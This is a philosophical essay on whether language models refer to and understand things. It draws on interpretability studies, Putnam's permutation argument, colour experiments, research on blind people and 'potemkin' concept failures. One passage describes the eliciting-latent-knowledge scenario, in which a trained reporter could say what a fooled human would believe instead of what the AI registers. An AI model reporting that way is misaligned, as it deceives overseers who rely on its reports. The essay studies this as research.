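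On the second condition, simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits any text a model could produce, so it can't be used to predict what the model will write. "It can work out what other people believe" is more informative because it predicts that the model will succeed on new stories about characters with mistaken beliefs.

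Titus's explanation of the Linda result is more informative than the remark about tokens. It implies that a model will go wrong where familiar word patterns suggest a different answer from the one the meaning supports. Some models made this mistake on an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and the models still gave it when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died.

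Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark. A lapse like this suggests that a familiar pattern produced the answer, but it does not show that the person or model cannot reason at all. Coding agents are harder for Titus to explain. When an agent finds and fixes a fault in a new program, a good explanation has to include why the fix works. It is hard to see how an explanation based on word statistics could do this without mentioning what the code does.

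Grzankowski and colleagues accept that debunking can work in some cases. A model that has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings will describe feelings whether or not it has any. They conclude that everyday talk gives some reason to credit models with beliefs, desires and knowledge, if these states do not require much, but that more caution is needed about consciousness. David Chalmers uses a weaker term, "quasi-belief", for what a system has if its behaviour merely fits the interpretation that it believes something. Anyone who thinks, like Harnad, that understanding involves feeling will not accept everyday talk as good evidence of understanding.

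### A system that picks out one property

The original cat program prints "cat" when shown a cat and does nothing else. Someone who knows how the program works can predict its output, including its mistakes, and gains nothing by adding that it believes a cat is present and wants to say so. Most interpretivists should therefore deny that it understands what a cat is, even if it never makes a mistake. This conclusion contradicts the referential-success criterion.

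An example from Sahlgren and Carlsson's *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) helps show what the cat program lacks. A person carrying something heavy walks up to a door and calls out "door!" A listener who points at the door and says "yes, it is" has picked out the right object but missed the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson count picking out the object as one kind of understanding among several, so they could say the program has a little of that kind.

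Some versions of interpretivism are less demanding. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a broad version of Dennett's view might credit beliefs to any system that chooses between behaviours according to the circumstances, including a chess computer. The cat program might then qualify, though only barely. An interpretivist could also treat understanding as a matter of degree, as Armstrong does, but would measure it differently. If an engineer raised the program's accuracy from 90% to 100%, its understanding of cats would improve by Armstrong's measure but hardly at all by the interpretivist's, because the program would still do nothing that beliefs about cats help to explain.

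## Whether anything inside a model settles which property it refers to

To decide whether a state is about cats or about black animals, an interpretivist asks which reading makes better sense of everything the system does. Many AI researchers look inside the system instead. But a state that responds to one property usually also responds to whatever accompanies it, so they face the same difficulty as anyone who tests the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs.

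### Harding's three tests

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into an experiment on a language model:

- **Information.** The model's activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

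Grammatical number is a good test case because the right answer is rarely in doubt. An English verb agrees with its subject, so "the man with the children" needs "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are".

Testing for information requires only a probe for grammatical number. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained such probes on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Their best probe was right 91% of the time on sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, but only 65% of the time where the model preferred the wrong one. The gap was already there when the model had just read the subject, before any misleading noun appeared, so the model had apparently stored the number badly from the start.

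To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, Harding proposes editing its activity to make every plausible probe's predictions of number less certain. For example, the probability a probe assigns to the subject being singular might fall from 99% to 50%. Many properties share the same activity, so the edit must also leave information about the others intact. Suppose the model originally gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses number, the edit should push both towards 50%. A switch to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would suggest that the edit had disturbed tense instead. Millière and Buckner report that erasing number information impairs subject-verb agreement.

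The misrepresentation test pushes the activity towards the right answer, which should improve the output if the activity was wrong. Giulianelli and colleagues had already tried something similar. They stopped the model after the subject, compared the probe's reading with the correct grammatical number, shifted the activity slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and let the model finish the sentence. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests", at −5.70 and −5.75, where a score closer to zero means a more probable word. After the edit, "suggests" scored clearly higher, at −5.69 against −6.44 for "suggest".

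Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 ordinary sentences (three more correct) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 nonsense variants (18 more correct). The gain is modest, but it supports the claim that the model uses what the probe reads. The experiment falls short of Harding's full test because the researchers did not check that information about other properties stayed the same. They checked only that the edit hardly changed the model's predictions for ordinary text.

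Edits of this kind can separate properties that usually go together. If the state recorded the number of the nearest noun, pushing it towards "plural" in "the man with the children" would be a correction. If it records the number of the subject, the same push introduces an error, and the model should start to prefer "are". Researchers can compare these predictions only for properties that differ in their test sentences. A subject's grammatical number usually matches the number of things it refers to, so separating those two properties takes a sentence in which, for example, "the scissors" refers to one pair.

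The tests also depend on an assumption about what the inputs stand for. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a small network that takes two pairs of items and determines whether the pairs are alike, that is, both matched or both mismatched. One of its states registers whether the second pair matches. If the items stand for faces, that state can represent the property of showing the same facial expression, and can misrepresent whether a pair has it. But with the same weights, the network could instead compare shapes or musical notes. Harding deliberately avoids this problem by specifying the task in advance and focusing on linguistic properties, which belong to the text the model receives.

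*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation test. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The 2025 paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for whether a state represents need not include the possibility of error. That may be right about whether a state represents something, but it is less helpful for deciding what the state represents. The frog's signal carries information about "fly or bee", and the frog uses that information, so only a standard of error favours "fly". Harding gets that standard from the task, whereas teleosemantics gets it from a history of selection.

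### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported on the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of millions. One of those features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

According to Anthropic, this feature responded to the bridge's English name, to discussions of the bridge in other languages, including Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. It also responded to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". An English name, a Greek sentence and a photograph look almost nothing alike, so the feature was not simply detecting a string of letters.

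A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have responded to all of these too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore stress that Templeton and colleagues also tested the feature's specificity by looking at what else activated it. The feature reached its strongest levels only when the bridge was in the input, although similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly.

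The weak responses are a problem for the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. As an invented example, suppose the feature is strongly active in 100 passages, all about the bridge, and weakly active in another 900, of which 50 are about the bridge. Then every passage with a strong response is about the bridge, but only 15% of all the passages where the feature is active are. What the feature is a good symbol for, in Armstrong's sense, therefore depends on whether X is "active" or "strongly active". The model's later layers also respond to weak activity, so a researcher cannot simply ignore it.

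Templeton and colleagues also tested what the feature did by turning it up, and Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its orange colour, its towers and its cables. Without this change, Claude had answered that it was an AI with no physical form.

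This experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes, and that its effects concern the bridge and not landmarks in general. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use, because the experiment raised its activity to ten times the normal maximum. The result is also consistent with the feature standing for the bridge, registering that a text is about the bridge, or directing the model to write about it. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding active concepts does not reveal what a system is representing as true or as a goal. A model in which "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

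### Eyes in prose, drawings and code

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) described a feature for eyes in the October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of Anthropic research presented as preliminary. The feature responds to prose about eyes in several languages and to characters that stand for eyes in typed faces, such as the colon in ":)" and the carets in "^_^". It also responds to eyes in SVG code, a text format for drawing circles, lines and other shapes. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes the researchers as saying that they found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, and that the responses depend on the rest of the drawing.

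That dependence on context makes the eye feature better evidence than a list of words would be. A colon usually has nothing to do with eyes. If the feature responds to a colon only when it is part of a face, describing what activates the feature in terms of characters would take a long description full of exceptions, while "eyes" covers the same cases briefly. Armstrong used a similar argument to conclude that a person's estimate of the temperature is about temperature rather than nerve signals.

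The feature could still represent depictions and mentions of eyes. Every known cause of its activation is a word, drawing or piece of code produced to stand for an eye. Testing the feature on more kinds of text cannot settle this, because each new kind adds another mention or depiction.

### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have some understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own mechanism:

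| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and images of one thing or property | A feature |
| State-of-the-world | One thing with another, as in the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player | Links between features, which the model updates as things change |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through a rule that covers them | A compact circuit that replaces memorised facts |

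The model that learned to add as on a clock, and then discarded its memorised answers, is an example of the principled kind.

They accept that a feature can be specific without being about anything. A model has to compress text to predict it efficiently, so some of its states will match whatever produced the text, and we should expect a correlation with the bridge. They therefore also require that the feature help cause the model's behaviour, and the amplification experiment is evidence that it does. They also discuss what could make an application of the concept correct or incorrect.

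Beckmann and Queloz caution that these mechanisms work alongside much cruder ones. The same model may also reproduce passages from its training text, continue common sequences of words, or use rules of thumb that exploit shallow correlations. They recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task rather than whether language models as a class understand. The same distinction matters for reference. If a model sometimes writes "San Francisco" because its bridge feature is active, and at other times because the phrase often follows "Golden Gate Bridge in", then no single state explains both answers. The bridge feature could be a perfect symbol for the bridge and still contribute nothing to some of the model's correct statements about it.

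Links between features might also help to settle what each one represents. A feature that the model links with San Francisco, suspension cables and the colour orange is a better match for the Golden Gate Bridge than for the Brooklyn Bridge. If a model had enough of these links, perhaps only one way of matching its features to things in the world would fit all the links.

### Newman's objection

Structure might settle what a model's states refer to, much as someone can work out which city a detailed but unlabelled map shows from the way its streets connect. The relations between the states might match relations in the world, without any one state resembling the thing it stands for.

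An objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 also applies here. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that a claim about structure alone has almost no content, because any collection with the right number of members has that structure if we can choose any relation between the members.

Suppose a model arranges six colour words (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple) in a ring. We can pair each word with a different object in a kitchen, such as "red" with a spoon and "orange" with a cup, and call two objects "neighbours" if and only if their words are next to each other in the ring. The objects then have the same structure as the words, but nobody would say that "red" refers to the spoon.

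The natural reply is to restrict which relations count. In the kitchen example, "neighbours" has no meaning apart from the pairing, whereas orange looks more like red than like blue regardless of any pairing. This restriction resembles Armstrong's requirement that a property have a simple definition that doesn't mention the symbol. With it in place, matching the structure is not trivial, and an experiment could show that a model fails to do it.

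### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued that structure leaves reference open even if every sentence keeps its truth value. Let π be a permutation, a rule that exchanges the things in the world with one another. Then change what every word refers to:

- If a name referred to x, it now refers to π(x).
- If a predicate applied to x, it now applies to π(x).

A sentence such as "a is F" is true under the new reading exactly when it was true under the old one, because the new reading changes what the name and the predicate refer to in matching ways. In Putnam's 1981 example, "a cat is on a mat" can be true because a cherry is on a tree.

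The colour circle makes this easier to see. Space the six colours evenly around a circle and turn it by two places:

| Word | Usual reference | Reference after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | yellow |
| orange | orange | green |
| yellow | yellow | blue |
| green | green | purple |
| blue | blue | red |
| purple | purple | orange |

"Orange is between red and yellow" is true, and under the new reading it means that green is between yellow and blue, which is also true. The distance between any two colours stays the same, so a model that represented only how similar the colours were could not distinguish the two readings.

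Still, of the 720 ways to match six words with six colours, only 12 preserve all the distances (six rotations and six mirror images). Showing the model what "red" refers to leaves two of the 12, and also showing it what "orange" refers to leaves only the usual reading. So two examples settle all six words, whereas they would settle only those two if the words had no structure.

Real colours are also less regular than this circle. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so turning the circle would change which colours are light and which are dark. A detailed enough record of the similarities between colours might therefore fit the real colours well in only one way, even without any examples.

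Putnam's general argument also applies to irregular structures, because he could reinterpret "lighter than" along with the colour words. Two replies appeal to something besides structure. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some properties and relations are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for reference. Being lighter is a real similarity between things, while the reinterpreted relation is an artificial list of pairs. Others argue that causes fix what a word refers to, since tomatoes and not lemons lead people to say "red". Putnam objected that one could reinterpret the word "cause" as well, but the proposal is that causal connections themselves fix reference, whatever the word "cause" refers to.

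### The colour and direction experiments

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether models trained only on text had learned the structure of colour. They compared the models with data in which 51 American English speakers had named 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space where the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. The researchers checked whether colour words with similar vectors in a model named colours that look alike. They also tried to map the vectors directly onto the colour space.

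Both methods found a significant match, closer for warm colours such as red than for cool ones. Part of this difference seemed to come from how people use the colour words, including in fixed phrases. The result shows that text carries information about how colours look to people. But the match was partial, and the experiment measured only structure, so it could not show that the word "red" was linked to the colour red.

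In a 2022 paper, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much language models could learn about directions and colours from a few examples. The models, from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, ranged from 124 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For directions, the examples were small grids of numbers written as text, each with one entry marking a position and a label such as "left". They then tested the models on new grids, including some that called for a related word missing from the examples, such as "right". For colours, they replaced the grids with numerical colour codes. The smaller models did badly, but the largest extended the pattern to several words missing from the examples.

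Some grids might have appeared in the training text, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. Rotation kept the directions' relations to one another but paired the words with different positions. As a further control, they assigned the words at random. The largest model performed much better with rotation than with random assignment.

This control was meant to rule out memorisation, but it also bears on Putnam's argument. The model could attach its direction words to the usual directions or to rotated ones, depending on the examples. What it had learned about how directions relate was therefore useful but did not settle which direction "left" stood for. The examples mostly settled that, much as one or two labels do on the colour circle. The model may still have had some preference for the usual directions, since text about maps, hands and sunsets has many clues to them.

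Later work has found the same kind of match on a larger scale. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained simple probes to read latitude and longitude off a model's activity for place names, and the probes worked well for places not used in training. This shows that the model stores a good deal of geography. But such a probe would fit a mirror image of the map just as well. If the researchers had reversed the sign of every longitude, the best probe would have had its longitude weights reversed and made errors of the same size. The model's links between place names and words such as "east" are evidence against the mirror image, unless one reinterprets those words too.

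Researchers have also compared models with one another. In January 2026, Quanta Magazine reported an argument that models trained on images and models trained on language may be converging on similar ways to encode the world as they grow more powerful.

### Søgaard's case for reference through world models

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, builds an argument for reference on such results. A world model, in this sense, is a broad network of concepts whose relations people can partly recognise, such as being a kind of something or being close in time. Training produces one because a language model is too small to memorise its text and has to guess well instead. Søgaard then argues:

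1. If models had learned only how words relate to other words, nobody could align their vectors with independently made representations without a dictionary or matched examples.
2. Researchers have done this across languages, and have also matched language models' vectors with those of image models and with measurements of brain activity.
3. So models have learned more than relations between words.

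The first premise seems too strong. If two languages match because people use both to write about the same world, the match shows only that each model has learned the relations between words well. Alignment with images is better evidence, since cameras recorded the images from real objects. But two unlabelled maps of Paris can match perfectly, and that match does not explain what makes either one a map of Paris.

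Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak from strong reference. Weak reference connects a model's states with another representation of the world, such as images, and strong reference connects them with the world itself. The evidence supports at least the weak kind. Søgaard adds, much as Rapaport did, that people too have access to the world only through representations. But things in the world cause those representations, and many theories of reference rely on such causal links.

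Søgaard gives three replies to Newman. First, the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so researchers cannot choose whatever relation makes the match succeed. Second, the match is only partial, unlike the perfect matches in Newman's argument. Third, people can, by definition, interpret a world model's relations. The first reply is the strongest, because a match under a fixed measure could fail. It does not help with the even colour circle, though, where rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The third reply again relies on the observer from Armstrong's account, who may recognise a relation that the model does not use.

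Søgaard therefore also requires that the model use the structure, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On Shea's account, a correspondence gives a system's states content if the system is sensitive to the relations between those states and the correspondence directly explains the system's success. Søgaard cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of databases of facts. Frances Egan objects that whether an explanation counts as direct seems to depend on what theorists find simple or useful, which could hardly determine what a state is about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what such an account would require of models that have dealt only with text.

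Søgaard ultimately combines structure with history, arguing that world models fix the reference of some words, such as those for colours, while chains of communication fix that of others, such as names. This division is plausible, because the relations between colours leave very few candidates for each word, whereas the relations between people wouldn't show which of two obscure men is called "Peano". Søgaard adds that history alone doesn't capture differences inside models. Suppose two models learn from the same sentence that Benny slams the door, but one predicts "door" from "slams" and the other from "Benny". Their histories are equally good, but the first seems to grasp slamming better.

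### Whether the model represents the world or what people write

A text-only model's states may match the world only because people write about it, in which case the states might represent what people write. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, defends a version of this view by treating a language model like a map or a scientific model. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, so what it represents depends on the norms for using it properly. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers define by choosing the training text and rewarding certain answers. Someone who treats its output as a direct description of the world is misusing it, as the tourist misuses the map.

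Ruyant gives three reasons. First, many tokens are only pieces of words, and part of a word does not stand for part of a thing. Second, developers train the models on text, not on data about the world. Third, developers call them language models.

The argument from tokens would also rule out human reference, since people refer to cats with a word whose letters don't stand for parts of a cat. The name is weak evidence, as Ruyant partly concedes in calling all three reasons debatable. The training data matter more, but text can carry information about other things, as a column of thermometer readings does about the weather. Ruyant accepts that a model might come to represent such hidden information if similarity determines what it represents, but rejects similarity as the test for the model as a whole. This leaves room for the view that the whole model is a tool for producing appropriate text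 while some of its internal states represent bridges or eyes.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leaves open exactly what they represent. Rhee takes a position between this and Ruyant's. He counts a model's features for particular things as indirect evidence of derivative reference, which models may inherit from human writers.

### Facts and what a human would believe

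AI safety researchers have faced a practical version of this question. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of a camera. The AI's internal states might register the theft even though a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

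Suppose the developers train a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal states. They can grade its answers only when they know the truth themselves. One possible reporter translates what the AI has registered about the diamond, while another works out what a person who saw the camera images would believe. The two give the same answers in every case the developers can grade and disagree only when the person would be fooled.

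This is the same problem as in the black cats example. "The diamond is there" and "a human would believe that the diamond is there" are either both true or both false in every training example, so success on those examples cannot show which property the reporter tracks. For a language model, the corresponding pair is "this is true" and "people write that this is true". Training on text encourages a model to track both, because it has to track people's opinions to predict what they will say and the facts to predict what will happen to them next.

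### An experiment that could separate the two

To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where the facts differ from what people write. Popular myths are imperfect test cases because the training text usually also contains corrections of them, so a model that rejects a myth may just be following better-informed writers. A cleaner experiment would control all the training text.

Suppose researchers simulate a town with many wells, some of which contain an invisible germ that the townspeople never discover. In their diaries, the townspeople call a well safe if its water is clear and unsafe if it is cloudy. They also record who drank from each well and who later fell ill. The researchers know which wells contain the germ, but they train a language model on the diaries alone.

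The important cases are clear wells with the germ and cloudy wells without it. Researchers could look for one state that follows contamination across these cases and another that follows the writers' opinion, then apply edits like Harding's. Suppose they push a state towards "contaminated". If the model then predicts more illness among the drinkers while the diarists still call the water safe, the state works as a record of the germ. If the diarists start to call the well unsafe but the model predicts no more illness, the state works as a record of opinion. A probe trained only on wells where contamination and opinion agree might have found either state, so the researchers would have to train it on the other wells too.

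A sceptic like Ruyant could reply that the first state still represents only a fact about text, that later diary entries will mention illness. Researchers could check this by adding a laboratory test for the germ to the simulation, showing the model the results for a few wells, and asking it to predict the rest. If the same state guides those predictions, the sceptic would have to extend the description to laboratory reports, and to each further kind of evidence that the state helped to predict, while "the well contains the germ" would cover them all. The sceptic could still object that typed laboratory results are text, but so is all the evidence available to a doctor who knows of the germ only from written reports.

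## Whether referring and understanding come apart in people and in models

Even if researchers could determine which property a model's state refers to, they would still have to ask whether the model understands it. Supporters of the referential-success criterion think reliable reference is enough for understanding. Evidence from people helps test this view, because brain damage and blindness can separate abilities that most people have together.

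### Naming things and defining words

Marconi distinguished the ability to apply words to things from the ability to connect words with other words. *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing* (Marconi, Manenti and colleagues, 2012) collected reports of patients who had lost much of one ability and kept most of the other. Referential tasks include naming a picture and choosing the picture that matches a word. Inferential tasks use only words, such as naming something from its definition.

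| Patient | Naming by sight | Matching words to pictures | Tasks with words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JB | 45.5% | 70% with similar pictures, 100% with dissimilar ones | 100% on matching words to definitions and to related words |
| ORL | 95–100% | 66%, choosing from four | 12% on word association |
| Patient with Alzheimer's disease | 100% | 98% | 79% and 67% on two tests of naming from definitions |

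JB had optic aphasia, which is difficulty naming things by sight. His pattern is fairly common, while the reverse is much rarer. ORL, who had a tumour in the left frontal lobe, also did badly at pairing synonyms. She scored only 48% at matching pictures with other pictures, so her difficulty went beyond words. The Alzheimer's patient found it hard to name things from definitions, while healthy people scored at least 87% on the same tests.

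Picking things out also involves more than one ability. Another patient, DT, named nine out of ten pictures when he saw them one at a time. When asked to point to one of two pictures, he named both and pointed at random. So whether DT meets the criterion depends on whether the tester asks him to name things or point to them.

JB is not a counterexample to the criterion, which states only a sufficient condition for understanding. ORL and the Alzheimer's patient come closer, because they named things almost perfectly despite having lost much of what they knew about the words. One explanation is that such patients go directly from seeing an object to naming it, bypassing the system that stores meanings. They would then be naming a hammer much as Brandom's parrot names red things. But these are only a few cases, and the Alzheimer's patient still got most of the definitions right. A defender of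 the criterion can also say that naming familiar objects in a clinic covers only a narrow range of situations.

Marconi and colleagues later scanned people's brains during two referential and two inferential tasks. All four tasks activated a large network in both hemispheres. The inferential tasks produced extra activity in left temporal areas, and the referential tasks produced extra activity in the right fusiform gyrus, part of a region that helps process objects without words. In an earlier experiment from 2005, ten people named drawings and ten others named things from descriptions. Those naming drawings showed more activity on the right, and those working from descriptions showed more in the left temporal lobe.

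The brain scans are weaker evidence than the patient data that reference is a separate ability. A task with pictures will engage areas that process pictures whether or not reference is separate, and most of the network was common to all the tasks. According to *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan*, people select a word from a visual concept in referential tasks and through associations in inferential tasks, but then turn it into sounds in a similar way. *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, a critical review, finds that the patient data support a double dissociation, meaning that either ability can fail while the other survives. However, *Inferential and referential competence* describes the neural basis of inferential processing as particularly puzzling.

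### What people blind from birth know about colour

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow and think "yellow" meant their texture. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that many people still share this intuition. They expect blind people to learn arbitrary facts about colour, such as that tomatoes are red, but not to understand it more deeply.

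Bedny's group found almost the opposite. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their study of 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. When asked the usual colour of a banana, only half the blind participants said yellow, whereas nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two books. Their explanations were also similar, with about half of each group saying that the colours of things like stop signs follow a convention, and about a quarter saying that the colours make such things easier to see.

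The participants could have been repeating what they had heard, so the researchers also asked about made-up objects. They described an imaginary island with green gems that supplied power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals around the home. Participants guessed whether the next object of the same kind would be the same colour. The two groups again gave similar answers, which suggests that the blind participants had a general understanding of why things have the colours they do.

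In an earlier experiment, reported in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture but only 0.35 for colour. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance simply by memorising descriptions. If they did, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of the three to put into words.

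Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Bats are mammals, so they probably have fur, and they fly, so they are probably shaped rather like birds. This kind of inference works badly for colour, since a polar bear is the same colour as a swan but not as a grizzly bear. Unlike the sighted participants' colour groups, the blind participants' groups followed biological relationships to some extent.

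These studies are good evidence that a person can refer to a property without ever experiencing it. If "yellow" did not mean *yellow* when a blind person used it, calling a banana some other colour would not be a mistake. The studies also suggest that such a person can understand quite a lot about the property. These findings are a problem for Peacocke's approach if having the concept of a colour requires recognising it by sight, because the approach would then imply that the blind participants lacked the concept or had a different one.

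Some differences remain. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in another study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them. The studies also do not settle what Jackson's Mary gained when she left her black-and-white room, because none of the tasks required knowing what it is like to see a colour.

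Language models seem to be in a similar position, since text contains much of the same information. *Learning about color from language* reports that patterns in English text predict which adjectives both blind and sighted people associate with colours, such as "hot" with red. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual.

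Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects whose colours served a purpose, as in a children's book. An individual sighted person's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group. The average was 0.59 for blind people, and GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with individual people's. For the differences within pairs, GPT-4's estimates correlated with the blind group's (0.60), but their correlation with the sighted group's (0.23) could be chance.

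One blind participant reasoned that a manual needs a single colour so that people can find it among other booklets. GPT-4 justified its answer with the phrase "most I've seen", although it had never seen anything. It had presumably picked up the phrase from sighted writers, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached the estimate. The comparison between blind people and text-only models is limited, because blind people touch, hear and use most of the things they talk about. Harnad's explanation of how blind people learn about colour relies on that contact, so it does not extend to a text-only model.

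### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues describe cases where a model fails to use a concept, even though its other answers would convince us that a person had understood it. They call such a failure a "potemkin", after the villages that were supposedly only façades. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

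The models had to do three things with each concept they had defined:

- **Classify.** The models decided whether an example fitted the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games that economics PhD students had devised, and 40 Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for biases.
- **Generate.** The models produced an example under certain constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy.
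- **Edit.** The models changed an example so that it did or did not fit, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The table gives the share of answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rates for classification so that guessing gives 100%. The table shows the undoubled rates, for which guessing would give 50%.

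| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A model might make such mistakes because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, like the person with the wrong syllable pattern for a haiku. To test this, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude-3.5 about 30%, so a consistent misconception can't fully explain their mistakes. But DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which was included only in this part of the study, each contradicted themselves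 only about 2% of the time.

In a broader test, models wrote questions, answered them, and then graded their own answers. One model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. On average, the grades were wrong 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound because a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct.

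The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not give people the tasks they gave the models. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but students often recite a definition correctly and then struggle to apply it. Spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post is also partly a matter of judgement, so disagreeing with the experts does not necessarily mean misunderstanding the concept.

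The researchers considered that a definition might be too easy a test. They simulated a stricter one, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass, and found that this improved its later performance only modestly. However, they then required it to answer ten more questions correctly, which is a very demanding standard for understanding a concept. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time on each question would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

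Much stronger models have since replaced these, so we can't use the rates to estimate how often a model from 2026 would fail. The study does support one part of the referential-success criterion, because the researchers found the mistakes by checking whether models could pick out examples.

### Human and model ratings of concepts

Models may also lack parts of a concept that people learn through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants, and covered 18 qualities of each word. Seven qualities, such as how exciting or how large the thing is, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience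 a flower by smelling it, and five concerned moving parts of the body.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. For each quality, they tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

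All six of the good results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. Gemini was also trained on images but produced none of them. Xu and colleagues therefore compared these two models with older ones and found that they had improved most on qualities closely related to vision, such as how easily people can picture a thing. How closely a quality relates to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. This suggests that training on images helps, although the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

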